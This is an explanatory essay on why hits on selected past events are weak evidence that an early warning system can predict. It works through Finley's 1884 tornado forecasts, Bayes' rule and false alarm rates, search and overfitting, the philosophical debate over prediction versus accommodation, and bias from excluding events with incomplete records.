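# Retrospective validation of early warning systems: why hits on selected past events are weak evidence of predictive skill

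## What early warning systems claim and how the claims are tested

An early warning system is a rule or model that raises an alarm when a defined harmful event looks likely within a stated time. Aid agencies use such systems for famine, weather services for tornadoes and floods, hospitals for sepsis, and regulators for financial crises. They range from a single threshold on one measurement to large statistical models that combine dozens of data sources.

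Most of the events that early warning systems are meant to predict are rare, so a new system may run for years before it has caught or missed enough of them for anyone to judge it. Developers therefore run the finished or nearly finished system on data from before some well-known disasters and check whether the alarm would have sounded. This is called back-validation, and a typical result is that "the system would have flagged five of five past crises."

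The claim that a system flagged five past crises omits most of what a reader needs before expecting it to warn of a sixth. It omits the number of alarms in years without a crisis, who chose the five crises and from how many, and whether the designers had those five in mind when they set the thresholds. It also omits any comparison with a simpler rule, which might have flagged all five as well.

In *CERES*, Pedersen (2026) describes a famine warning model that estimates each week, for 43 high-risk countries, the probability of a food crisis within 90 days. It uses the IPC, the standard international scale of food insecurity, on which Phase 3 is crisis, Phase 4 emergency and Phase 5 famine. A country enters the top alert tier when its probability of Phase 4 or worse reaches one half, or when at least three separate kinds of warning signal are high at once. Pedersen ran the model on Somalia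 in July 2011, South Sudan in February 2017, Yemen in June 2021 and Tigray in March 2022, and it placed all four in the top tier. Pedersen acknowledges that the model's coefficients were chosen with knowledge of these events and that the results are "in-sample sanity checks only".

How many crises a system flags can also depend on what counts as an alarm. *ASRI* (Farzulla and Maksakov, 2026) presents an index of systemic risk in cryptocurrency markets and applies it to four crises of 2022 and 2023. In the January 2026 version of the paper, a statistical test for abnormal index values around each crisis detects all four, but the index crosses its own alert threshold in only three, missing the collapse of the Terra/Luna currencies.

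### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Before counting anything, the developer has to define the event, the alarm, and the longest lead time (the time between the alarm and the event) that still counts. Each period the system monitors then falls into one of four categories.

The standard example is from 1884. That spring John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, twice a day and mostly for eight hours at a time. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the three months of forecasts into one table:

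| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

A hit is an event that followed an alarm, a miss is an event with no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm with no event. Four ratios follow from the counts:

- The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the periods watched: 51 of 2,803, or 1.8%.
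- Sensitivity is the share of events that an alarm preceded: 28 of 51, or 55%.
- The false alarm rate is the share of periods without an event in which the alarm was on: 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that an event followed: 28 of 100, or 28%.

Names for these measures vary between fields, and two are easy to confuse. The World Meteorological Organization's guide to checking forecasts, *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, distinguishes the false alarm *rate*, the share of quiet periods in which an alarm was issued, from the false alarm *ratio*, the share of alarms that turned out false. Finley's 72 false alarms give a rate of 2.6% and a ratio of 72%.

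Any of these numbers can mislead on its own. A siren that sounds constantly has a sensitivity of 100%, and one that never sounds has a false alarm rate of zero. "Four of four" is a sensitivity, the share of events that were preceded by an alarm. Someone who hears an alarm wants to know how often an event follows one, which sensitivity doesn't measure.

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no, and someone then chooses the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen event case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Pedersen reports an AUC of 0.84 for CERES on about 17 cases held back from a set of 87, with a 95%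 interval from 0.63 to 1.00. Pedersen calls this consistent with chance. Strictly, the whole interval is above 0.5, but 17 cases are too few to reliably distinguish a mediocre model from a perfect one.

An AUC can't be calculated from four famines alone, because it also requires non-event cases. It doesn't depend on the base rate either. If a system is applied to twice as many quiet periods of the same kind, its AUC stays the same while its false alarms double and its precision falls.

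### Finley's 96.6% and the idea of skill

Finley reported the percentage of forecasts of both kinds that were correct, which was 96.6% (28 plus 2,680 out of 2,803). He did not report any of the four ratios above.

Two months later the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert published a reply. A forecaster who wrote "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, quote a letter to *Science* from the same summer that made a similar point: "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Gilbert objected that Finley had treated "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult forecasts, when districts normally have no tornado. He still said the work shows "encouraging progress", in a passage reproduced by Halbert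 (2021) in *Library Series*.

He was right about that too, and his way of showing it is still in use. Finley issued 100 tornado forecasts, and tornadoes came in 51 of the 2,803 cases. Had he scattered his 100 forecasts at random, he could have expected 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits. He got 28, which is some 15 times as many. Gilbert took the lucky hits out of both the successes and the total of forecast or observed tornadoes:

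(28 − 1.8) / (28 + 72 + 23 − 1.8) = 0.216

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another measure that November, equivalent to sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. Finley's forecasts score 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523 on it. Murphy also reports that a writer named Curtis later applied Gilbert's measure to new forecasts by Finley, for June 1885, and got 0.14.

Behind these formulas is the idea of skill, meaning improvement over a reference forecast that takes no expertise to make. The general form is

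skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

so that 0 means no better than the reference and 1 means perfect. The WMO guide lists the usual references: random chance, the long-term average, and persistence, which is the forecast that nothing will change. A developer who wants to claim skill for new events also has to measure it on cases that played no part in building the system.

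Measured skill depends heavily on the choice of reference. With percentage correct as the score, Finley's skill is 0.36 against random forecasts with the same number of alarms, but −0.86 against always forecasting "no tornado". The második figure is negative because percentage correct counts every error equally, and Finley made 95 errors where the no-tornado rule makes 51. But all 51 of those errors are missed tornadoes. Finley caught 28 of them and raised 72 false alarms, so his forecasts are better than the no-tornado rule for anyone who thinks a missed tornado is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Ebert and Milne point out that a missed disaster is usually far worse than a false alarm.

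Pedersen used the Brier score to evaluate the famine model CERES on its forecasts of Phase 3 or worse. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. CERES scored 0.0066 on the four famines, while a persistence forecast, which assumes current conditions continue, scored 0.0494. Pedersen calls persistence a strong competitor because all four places were already at Phase 3 or 4 on the forecast date.

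The other comparison, with a forecast that assigns every region the historical base rate of 65%, is less fair than it looks. Pedersen gives that forecast a score of 0.2275, which is what it would average (0.65 × 0.35) across a population in which 65% of regions are in crisis. But all four test cases were crises, and on those a constant 65% forecast scores 0.35², or 0.1225. A constant 100% forecast scores a perfect 0, better than CERES, because the test includes no cases without a crisis.

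### What each kind of test hides from the system

Finley issued his forecasts before the weather arrived, and the only problem was how they were scored. Back-validation has a further problem because the people building the system usually already know the outcomes. Tests on past and future data differ mainly in how much of that knowledge they exclude.

In a test on selected past events, the developers already know which events happened, choose which ones to include, and may have tuned the system with those events in mind.

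An in-sample fit to a full record also tests the system on the same data used to set its parameters. It is still more informative than a test on a handful of disasters, because the full record includes years without disasters, which are needed to calculate a false alarm rate and precision.

In a backtest, developers pick a past date, give the system only what was known by then, record its forecast, and move the date forward. Seismologists call this pseudo-prospective testing. Doing it properly is laborious. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (2026), a review of models for climate hazards, asks developers to rebuild the data as the warning service would have had them on the day, without later corrections. Information about the outcome can still leak in, often through the developers. *Can we create a ‘race to the top’ for weather forecasts* (2026), which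 deals with forecasts for small farmers, warns that choosing features, thresholds or regions after looking at the test results inflates the reported skill, even if the model never trained on the test data.

A test on another population checks the system against outcomes from places or groups whose data were not used to build it, such as a different hospital or river basin. The climate-hazard review distinguishes tests on new regions from tests on new events, new periods and new sensors, and a system that passes one may well fail another. For example, a flood model that works on an unfamiliar river in the same decade has not been tested under a changed climate.

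A prospective test fixes the forecasts before the outcomes exist or before anyone has looked at them. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes a delayed version, in which the events have already happened but the model has no access to any data from after the forecast date.

Researchers who use several of these tests often say explicitly which one they consider the strongest evidence. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) treats its kind of backtest as preparation for genuine forecasting, or as a complement where genuine forecasting is not yet feasible. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026), which tests a detector of new research fields, reports its results for 2017 to 2022 separately from six sealed predictions whose outcomes are unknown. It says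 of the historical results, "It cannot, by itself, prove anything about the future." It also acknowledges that the first four sealed predictions do not use quite the same version of the detector that produced the historical results, so they leave that version untested. The fifth is the first to test that exact version, and the sixth tests it on newer data.

The order of the five is only a rough ranking. A prospective test with three events may provide weaker evidence than a careful backtest with three hundred. Prospective tests also take time that people facing a famine or flood may not have.

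### What a sanity check is good for

Running a system on the events it was built on does have a use, as earthquake researchers have explained. In August 2009 the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international testing group, began an experiment in which modelers submitted forecasts for Italy covering the next five or ten years. While the experiment was running, *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) compared twelve of the forecasts with catalogs of past Italian earthquakes. The modelers had typically fitted their models to some or all of those earthquakes.

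Failing a retrospective test is therefore more informative than passing one. A forecast may pass because it fits the data that shaped it, but if it cannot account even for earthquakes its makers already knew about, something is probably wrong. The cause might be a software error, a misunderstanding of what the forecast was supposed to cover, poor data, bad luck, or a mistaken idea about how earthquakes occur. Testing against past earthquakes can help modelers find a software error in the first month of a ten-year experiment rather than the last.

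The exercise also revealed a fault in the rules of the experiment. The participants had agreed to express their uncertainty with a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. Werner and colleagues counted the larger Italian earthquakes in twenty five-year periods from 1907 to 2006 and found a mean of 8.55 and a variance of 23.73. Under a Poisson distribution, about nineteen of the twenty counts should have fallen within the expected range, but four fell outside it. Even a forecast with the correct average would therefore fail the official test too often, and the organizers could learn this from old data without waiting for new earthquakes.

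Pedersen likewise uses four famines only to establish that the CERES model is "not trivially broken", and adds that any reasonable model should flag crises this severe. If CERES had left Somalia in July 2011 in its lowest tier, it would have needed repair before issuing any forecasts. It put Somalia in a higher tier, so the test rules out that one failure. CERES gave Somalia a 74% probability of Phase 4 or worse but gave Yemen in 2021 only 53%, just above the threshold of one half, even though Pedersen knew about Yemen when choosing the coefficients.

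## What a hit on a known event can show: the probability argument

Suppose a system warns of banking crises, and its alarm is either on or off each year for each country it covers. Crises begin in 2% of these country-years, and the developer reports that the alarm was on before each of six past crises. The alarm now comes on for another country, whose finance ministry wants to know how likely a crisis is.

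Six hits in six crises are evidence about the system's sensitivity, the chance of an alarm given a crisis. The ministry needs to know its precision, the chance of a crisis given an alarm, which Bayes' rule relates to sensitivity.

### From sensitivity to precision

Write C for a crisis, A for an alarm, and P(A | C) for the probability of an alarm given a crisis. There are two ways to calculate the probability that a country-year has both, and they must agree:

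P(A | C) × P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A)

Dividing both sides by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

P(C | A) = P(A | C) × P(C) / P(A)

Every alarm comes either before a crisis or in a quiet year, so P(A) is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. With s for the sensitivity, f for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the rule becomes

precision = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The ministry knows that b is 0.02, and it can take the developer's result at face value and set s to 1. The developer has not reported f. Here is what 1,000 country-years would look like for three possible values:

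| Share of quiet years with the alarm on | Alarms before a crisis | False alarms | Chance that a new alarm means a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 49 | 29% |
| 30% | 20 | 294 | 6% |
| 80% | 20 | 784 | 2.5% |

If the alarm is on in 80% of quiet years, hearing it raises the estimated chance of a crisis from 2% to 2.5%, and the ministry can safely ignore it. If the alarm is on in only 5% of quiet years, it deserves a serious response, even though most alarms will still be false.

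All three systems flag six of six past crises, so that result does not distinguish them. The developer could easily do so by counting alarms in quiet years. At a crisis rate of 2% a year, six crises imply a record of about 300 country-years, of which about 294 were quiet. A system with a 5% false alarm rate would have raised an alarm in about 15 of those quiet years, and one with an 80% rate in about 235. A count of 15 in 294 puts the false alarm rate between roughly 3% and 8% (a 95% interval, if the years are independent). If the sensitivity is 100%, the precision is then between about 20% and 40%.

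Bayes' rule also has a form in odds, which makes it easier to see why false alarms matter so much when events are rare:

odds of a crisis after an alarm = odds before × (s / f)

Before the alarm, the odds of a crisis are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Sensitivity can't exceed 1, so only a low false alarm rate can make s / f large. For an alarm to make a crisis as likely as not, s / f has to reach 49, so the alarm can be on in at most about 2% of quiet years.

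Adding a few quiet years to the test does not solve the problem if the developer calculates precision from the test set. Suppose the developer picks six crises and six quiet years, and the system's false alarm rate is 30%. The alarm will be on in all six crisis years and, on average, 1.8 of the quiet ones, so about 77% of alarms will be correct. In use, where there are 49 quiet years for every crisis, the same system's precision is 6%. The developer can still use the quiet years in a balanced test to estimate f, but has to calculate precision from the formula, using the real base rate.

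### The prosecutor's fallacy

Confusing the chance of an alarm given a crisis with the chance of a crisis given an alarm is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and Schumann (1987) named the error in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, after one of them talked to an experienced deputy district attorney. The attorney believed that a defendant who shares the culprit's blood type is 90% likely to be guilty if 10% of the population has that type. But 10% is the chance that an innocent person would match, while the chance that a person who matches is innocent also depends on the strength of the other evidence.

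Thompson and Schumann illustrate the mistake with a different example. Suppose every lawyer owns a briefcase, and so does one in ten people overall. The attorney's method implies that a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, but most people with briefcases are probably not lawyers, because non-lawyers far outnumber lawyers. In the blood-type case, a juror who thought the defendant 20% likely to be guilty before hearing about the match should raise that estimate to 71%.

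They also tested how the wording of the evidence affects people's judgments. In their first experiment, 144 students read about a robbery in which the suspect's hair matched a hair from the robber's ski mask. Half of them read that there was only a 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent, and 16 of those 72 put the probability of guilt at exactly 98%, the figure the fallacy produces. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, about 20,000 in a city of a million, and 3 of those 72 answered 98%. Counts seem to help people avoid the fallacy, and "of 314 alarms, 20 came before a crisis" is harder to misread than "the system caught 100% of crises". However, 12 of the students who read the counts gave the match no weight at all, compared with 6 of the others.

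Thompson and Schumann also describe an experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff, in which people had to judge whether a man was a professor or a business executive, knowing that he belonged to the "Bears Club". When asked what information they would want, most chose the percentage of professors who are Bears. Only half also wanted the percentage of executives who are Bears, which matters just as much. Readers make the same mistake with an early warning system if they ask how many crises it caught but not how often its alarm was on in quiet years.

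Boettiger and Hastings applied the idea to ecology and climate science in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). Researchers in those fields look for statistical signs, such as rising variance, that a lake or fishery is approaching a tipping point, and they often test them on records of past collapses. Boettiger and Hastings compare this with *People v. Collins*, where the California Supreme Court reversed a conviction in 1968. An expert witness had put the chance that a random person would match the culprit's description at less than 1 in 12 million, but in a large enough population several innocent people may match.

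A stable ecosystem can collapse by chance, with no tipping point approaching. This is rare, but a researcher who searches history for collapses will find these chance collapses along with the others. In simulations by Boettiger and Hastings, chance collapses often showed the warning signs too.

### How little six events establish

So far the example has assumed that six hits out of six mean a sensitivity of 100%. Six events are too few to show that. If the true sensitivity is s, and each crisis is an independent draw, the chance of six hits in a row is s⁶. The lower end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is the value of s at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

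s⁶ = 0.025, so s = 0.54

Six hits in six events are therefore compatible with a system that misses nearly half of all crises. Four hits in four events, which Pedersen reported for the famine model CERES, are compatible with a sensitivity of 40% by the same calculation. Even this calculation favors CERES, because the interval is valid only for events that were not used to build the model.

A developer who wants to be 95% confident that a system's sensitivity is above 90% needs 29 hits without a miss. A system with a sensitivity of exactly 90% would hit 28 events in a row 5.2% of the time, and 29 in a row 4.7% of the time. NASA has a standard method for showing, with 95% confidence, that an inspector can find 90% of flaws of a given size. It requires 29 flawed specimens, and the demonstration must also show that the inspector rarely reports flaws that aren't there.

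Doctors use a shortcut for the same problem. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain that after n operations without a given complication, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. They recommend the rule for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without the complication can rule out a rate above roughly 5%, but not a rate of 4%. The same rule applies to an early warning system if we treat a missed crisis as the complication.

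NASA can make more flawed specimens, but researchers have to wait for more banking crises to happen. A system covering 50 countries would see about one crisis a year at a 2% annual base rate, so collecting 29 crises would take about 29 years. The record of quiet country-years would grow about 49 times as fast, which is another reason to report it.

Uncertainty about sensitivity matters less to someone who acts on an alarm than to someone who relies on the absence of one. If the system with the 5% false alarm rate has a sensitivity of 54%, an alarm means an 18% chance of a crisis, instead of 29% with perfect sensitivity. That difference is much smaller than the one between a false alarm rate of 5% and one of 80%. When there is no alarm, the chance of a crisis is zero with perfect sensitivity, but about 1%, half the base rate, with a sensitivity of 54%. A ministry that cuts its reserves because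 there is no alarm is relying on high sensitivity, which six events can't establish.

### Searching until something fits

An indicator with no skill can also flag six of six crises. If its alarm is on 30% of the time, and the timing has nothing to do with crises, the chance that it is on before all six is 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. A developer who picked one indicator in advance and got this result would have good reason to be impressed.

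Developers usually try more than one. Ten indicators, each with ten thresholds and ten time windows, make 1,000 variants. Suppose for simplicity that each variant is on 30% of the time and that none has any skill. If they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them flags all six crises is

1 − (1 − 0.000729)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.52

So the search has a slightly better than 50% chance of finding a variant with a perfect record even if none of the variants has predictive skill. The developer may then publish that variant without mentioning the other 999, and readers could not tell from the published result alone that there had been a search.

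The chance that a search succeeds depends heavily on how often the alarm is on. If it is on 80% of the time, a single indicator without skill has a 26% chance of catching all six crises, and the best of ten independent ones has a 95% chance. If it is on 5% of the time, the developer would need to try about 44 million independent variants to have an even chance of finding one that catches all six. Knowing only that a system flagged all six crises is therefore not enough to tell how likely that result was by luck.

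The 52% figure holds only if the variants are independent, and real variants are not. Alarms set to come on at 10% and 10.5% annual credit growth, for example, will be on in mostly the same years. If the 1,000 variants behave like 100 independent ones, the chance of a lucky perfect record falls to 7%. If they are all identical, the chance is 0.07%, the same as for a single variant.

Correlation between variants doesn't change the average number of lucky perfect records, which remains 0.73 per search of 1,000 variants, but it makes them cluster, so most searches produce none and a few produce dozens. A developer may see that forty neighboring thresholds also flag six of six events and call the result robust, even though all forty matches come from the same coincidence.

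The calculation also treats the six crises as independent. If all six began in the same autumn after the same global shock, an indicator of global conditions would be on for all of them or for none. Its chance of hitting all six by luck would be 30% on the first try.

Finance has studied this problem more than most fields because trading rules are easy to test on old prices. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates how good the best of several worthless strategies will look. It measures performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. With one year of data and ten independent strategies whose true ratio is zero, the best is expected to show a ratio of 1.57. With five years of data, according to the paper, trying more than about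 45 strategies makes it almost certain that a worthless one will reach 1.

Bailey and colleagues also assume independent trials, and they suggest using principal component analysis, a statistical method, to estimate the number of distinct trials in an overlapping set. This requires a record of the trials, but they note that financial analysts rarely report how many they ran. A recession rule found by search is similarly hard to judge when its developers don't report how many rules they tried.

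The chance that an indicator with a perfect record is skilled depends on how many of the candidates were skilled to begin with. An indicator without skill has a 0.07% chance of flagging all six crises, but it would be another instance of the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude that an indicator which flagged all six has a 99.93% chance of being skilled. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 candidates is skilled, and that a skilled indicator always flags all six crises. Then a candidate with a perfect record has a 58% chance of being skilled. If only 1 in 10,000 is skilled, the chance is 12%. If a developer tests a single indicator that, based on economic theory, already had an even chance of working, the chance after six hits is above 99.9%.

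### Overfitting

Picking the luckiest of 1,000 variants is one way to overfit, which means fitting a rule to chance patterns in the data that will not recur. Developers can overfit a rule by adjusting a single number.

Suppose the system gives each country-year a score, and the developer sets the alarm threshold just below the lowest score among the six crises. The system then flags all six, and would do so even if the scores were random. If the next crisis comes from the same population as the first six, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all seven. It has a 1 in 7 chance of ranking last and falling below the threshold. The expected sensitivity on new crises is therefore 6/7, or 86%, rather than the 100% the developer observed.

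If the scores are random numbers, the alarm will also be on in an average of 86% of quiet years. Hits are therefore likely even if the score has no skill, and only the false alarm rate can show whether it is any good.

For models that predict a quantity, such as the fall in national income after a crisis, statisticians have an exact formula for the gap between performance on old and new data. Suppose that a linear model has the right form, that the developer fits its p adjustable numbers to n observations by least squares, and that the outcomes contain independent noise with variance σ². Then the expected mean squared errors are

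- on the data used for fitting: σ² × (1 − p/n)
- on new outcomes for the same inputs: σ² × (1 + p/n)

and the expected gap is 2σ²p/n. The fitted numbers absorb some of the noise in the old data, which makes the model look better there and makes it worse by the same amount on new data. With three adjustable numbers and six observations, the error on new data is three times the error on the old. With three adjustable numbers and 300 observations, the two differ by about 2%.

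A yes-or-no alarm needs a different formula, but its developers also have to make many choices based on very few events. A modeler who uses six crises to set a threshold, a time window and the weights of four indicators has as many adjustable numbers as events.

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a more general correction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives as

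estimated predictive accuracy = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term is how well the model fits the data after tuning. The second is a penalty for having tuned it. An extra parameter is worth adding only if it improves the fit by more than it costs.

Akaike's correction penalizes the parameters of the final model but not the models that the developer tried and dropped. Bailey and colleagues criticize its use in finance for this reason. They point out that if a check for overfitting wrongly passes 5% of bad models, a researcher who tries 20 bad models can expect one to pass. The variant that won the search among 1,000 may have only one threshold, so Akaike's penalty would be tiny even though the search was very flexible.

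Counting parameters also works poorly for some modern machine learning models, which can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses how this "benign" overfitting conflicts with the usual expectation that simpler models generalize better. A perfect fit to past data therefore doesn't show whether such a model will predict well, so its developers have to test it on new cases.

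### Whether it matters when the data became known

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether evidence supports a theory less if the theory's author already had it. In their terms, a theory *accommodates* data if its author built it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been built to. Predictivism is the view that prediction supports a theory more than accommodation does. William Whewell held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes mainly "impress the ignorant vulgar".

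John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known argument on Mill's side in 1921, calling the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that when someone thought of a theory doesn't affect how well it fits the data. He thought prediction seems to matter because people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it. That other reason makes the theory more credible, and a theory that was only a guess gains no support from being proposed first.

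The search example supports Keynes. After six hits, one indicator was 58% likely to be skilled and another was more than 99.9% likely. The two differed only in how plausible each was beforehand, and the calculation did not use the order of events.

Data can also clearly support a hypothesis that someone built from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an example from the philosopher Colin Howson. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, finds that a certain share are black, and concludes that about the same share of all the tickets in the urn are black. The draws support this conclusion well, even though it came from them. The 2% base rate in the banking example is an estimate of this kind, and nobody would reject it just because it is based on past crises.

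Against this, Ronald Giere argued that data used to build a hypothesis cannot support it, because they could not have refuted it. Deborah Mayo replied that this argument is ambiguous, since a good fit may be guaranteed *whatever the data are* or *whether or not the hypothesis is true*, and only the second is a problem. Her example is the average test score of a class. The calculated average will fit the scores whatever they are, but a false value for the average would not.

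Mayo's distinction applies to early warning systems. A threshold set just below the lowest score among six crises will produce six hits whether or not the score has skill, so the hits are not evidence of skill. Setting the threshold this way does not guarantee a low false alarm rate. If the alarm is on in only 5% of 294 quiet years, a score without skill would very rarely do as well, so the result is good evidence of skill even though the developer set the threshold on the same record. It would not be good evidence if the developer had also searched thousands of scores for the one with the fewest false alarms.

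For the same reason, Mayo objects to searching. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts one of her examples, in which researchers compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. They found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations would probably have appeared even if none of the relationships were real.

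A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why many people give special weight to predictions. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person about the hundredth flip. Maher argues that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, because the chance of guessing them all is one in 2⁹⁹, whereas reciting known results is no evidence of such a method.

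In Marc Lange's variation on the example, the 99 flips alternate between tails and heads. The person who only watched them then seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. Advance prediction adds most when outsiders have no other way to tell whether the fit reflects a real pattern.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, reach a similar conclusion from statistics. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. In their main example, as summarized by the Stanford Encyclopedia, Annie Accommodator builds a theory using all the data, while Penny Predictor builds hers on the first part and then predicts the rest accurately. If they arrive at the same theory, it makes no difference which data each started with. If their theories differ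 but a reader can calculate and compare the Akaike scores, it still makes no difference, because the penalty in the score already accounts for the risk that Annie overfitted.

However, when the reader doesn't know what Penny's and Annie's theories are or how they built them, Penny's success on the later data is a sign that she did not overfit the earlier data, and there is no such sign for Annie. Hitchcock and Sober don't estimate how often real cases are like this.

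*An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) reports that most philosophers who defend prediction now hold a version of this view. They regard prediction as a sign of something else that makes a hypothesis more credible, such as a reliable method. Few still think prediction has value in itself, because it is hard to explain why the history of a hypothesis should affect whether it is true.

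A practical question is whether a developer may use the same data to tune a model and to argue for it. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *Model-Selection Theory*, give an example in which different data serve the two purposes. Two formulas each have three adjustable numbers, and the data contain no noise. Three data points fix the numbers in both formulas, which then fit equally well, so there is no reason yet to prefer either. A fourth point fits only one of the formulas, which refutes the other.

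With noisy data the separation disappears, because every new observation can both shift the best values of the adjustable numbers and make one formula more credible than the other. Steele and Werndl conclude that a general ban on using data twice is a mistake, even under statistical methods designed to prevent overfitting.

For early warning systems, Keynes is right if the reader has the complete record: the rule, every variant the developer tried, and every alarm in every quiet year. That reader can calculate the false alarm rate and allow for the number of variants tried, so learning when the rule was written would add nothing. Usually, though, the reader knows only that the rule caught "six of six" crises, and then Hitchcock and Sober are right. This reader can't tell a well-founded indicator from the luckiest of a thousand, and successful forecasts of later crises would be evidence that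 the indicator is well founded.

Complete records are also harder to produce than you would expect from Keynes's argument. An economist who chooses credit growth as an indicator of banking crises has probably read about 2008, so knowing the outcome has shaped the choice even though the economist has no search to report. A count of variants will also leave out the indicators that never came to mind because they hadn't moved before famous crises. Nobody has to reconstruct how an indicator was chosen to test it on forecasts of future crises.

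Known events have one advantage, which Dellsén contributed to the debate. A researcher who has already committed to a hypothesis has a motive to make the data agree with it, and data that existed before the hypothesis can't have been altered for that purpose. This could matter for early warning systems when the developer also decides what counts as a crisis. A developer with a forecast on record may be inclined to classify a troubled bank merger as a banking crisis. If the six crises came from a list that someone else published before the system existed, at least their dates can't have been adjusted to fit the system.

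## Why events with complete records are not typical events

A published list of crises gives their dates but not the data that a warning system needs. A system that uses quarterly bank lending data can only run on crises in countries that published those data. The developer drops the other crises, usually noting in the methods section that events with missing data were excluded.

Testing a system only on events with complete records can make it look better than it is, because whatever made a record complete may also have made the event easier to predict. This can happen even though the selection rule ignores whether the system would have caught the event.

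### How missing data select the events

Large events leave more data than small ones. A flood that destroys a city leaves river-gauge readings, satellite images, insurance claims and perhaps a public inquiry, while a flood that ruins forty farms may leave only a paragraph in a local newspaper. The large flood probably also followed heavier rain over a wider area, which makes it easier to forecast. Recent events tend to have better records than old ones, as do events in countries that can afford many instruments, and those instruments also give a warning system more data. Developers who write test questions from news reports end up with a similar selection, because they can use only events that someone reported.

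Suppose a country has 40 floods in 20 years, 12 large and 28 small, and only 10 have complete records. The table shows how many of the 40 a warning system catches, including those it would catch if the missing data were available.

| | Complete record | Incomplete record | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large floods | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 12 of 12 |
| Small floods | 1 of 2 | 8 of 26 | 9 of 28 |
| All floods | 9 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 21 of 40 |

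The developer can see only the first column and reports a sensitivity of 90%. The real figure is 21 of 40, or 52.5%.

A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem, because it accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and these ten floods weren't chosen at random. For 9 hits in 10 events, the exact 95% interval runs from 55.5% to 99.7%, but the true hit rate is below 55.5%.

The developer could instead report the range of possible sensitivities, from 22.5% (9 of 40) if the system would have missed all 30 of the other floods to 97.5% (39 of 40) if it would have caught them all. This range is too wide to be much use, but calculating it requires no guess about the missing data.

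The system caught all the recorded large floods and half of the recorded small ones. Weighting these rates by the number of floods of each size gives an estimate of (12 × 1 + 28 × 0.5) / 40, or 65%, for all 40 floods. This is closer to the truth, but the estimate for the 28 small floods depends on only two of them, and those two may also have been unusually easy to predict.

Excluding events with incomplete records can also make a system look worse than it is. A government may put its best instruments on rivers whose floods have surprised it before, in which case the complete records come from the events that are hardest to predict. Knowing only that the developer excluded incomplete records, a reader can't be sure whether this made the system look better or worse, though in most fields I would be surprised if big, well-monitored events were harder to predict.

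Some records exist only because something went wrong. American air accident investigators routinely reconstruct what a crew did in the 72 hours before a crash, including how much they slept. Suppose a fatigue alarm that comes on when a pilot has slept less than six hours would have come on before 7 of 10 crashes. Nobody has reconstructed the sleep of the crews who landed safely. If the developer uses those crews' ordinary duty logs and counts them as rested unless the logs record tiredness, the system will seem to produce almost no false alarms.

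### Balanced samples and forecasts of state failure

Quiet periods seldom leave records, so a developer has to compile them one at a time, and often stops after collecting about as many quiet periods as events. Precision calculated on a balanced sample like this is far too high, as it was with six crises and six quiet years. A system with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a precision of 90% on a balanced sample, but only 8.3% at a base rate of 1%.

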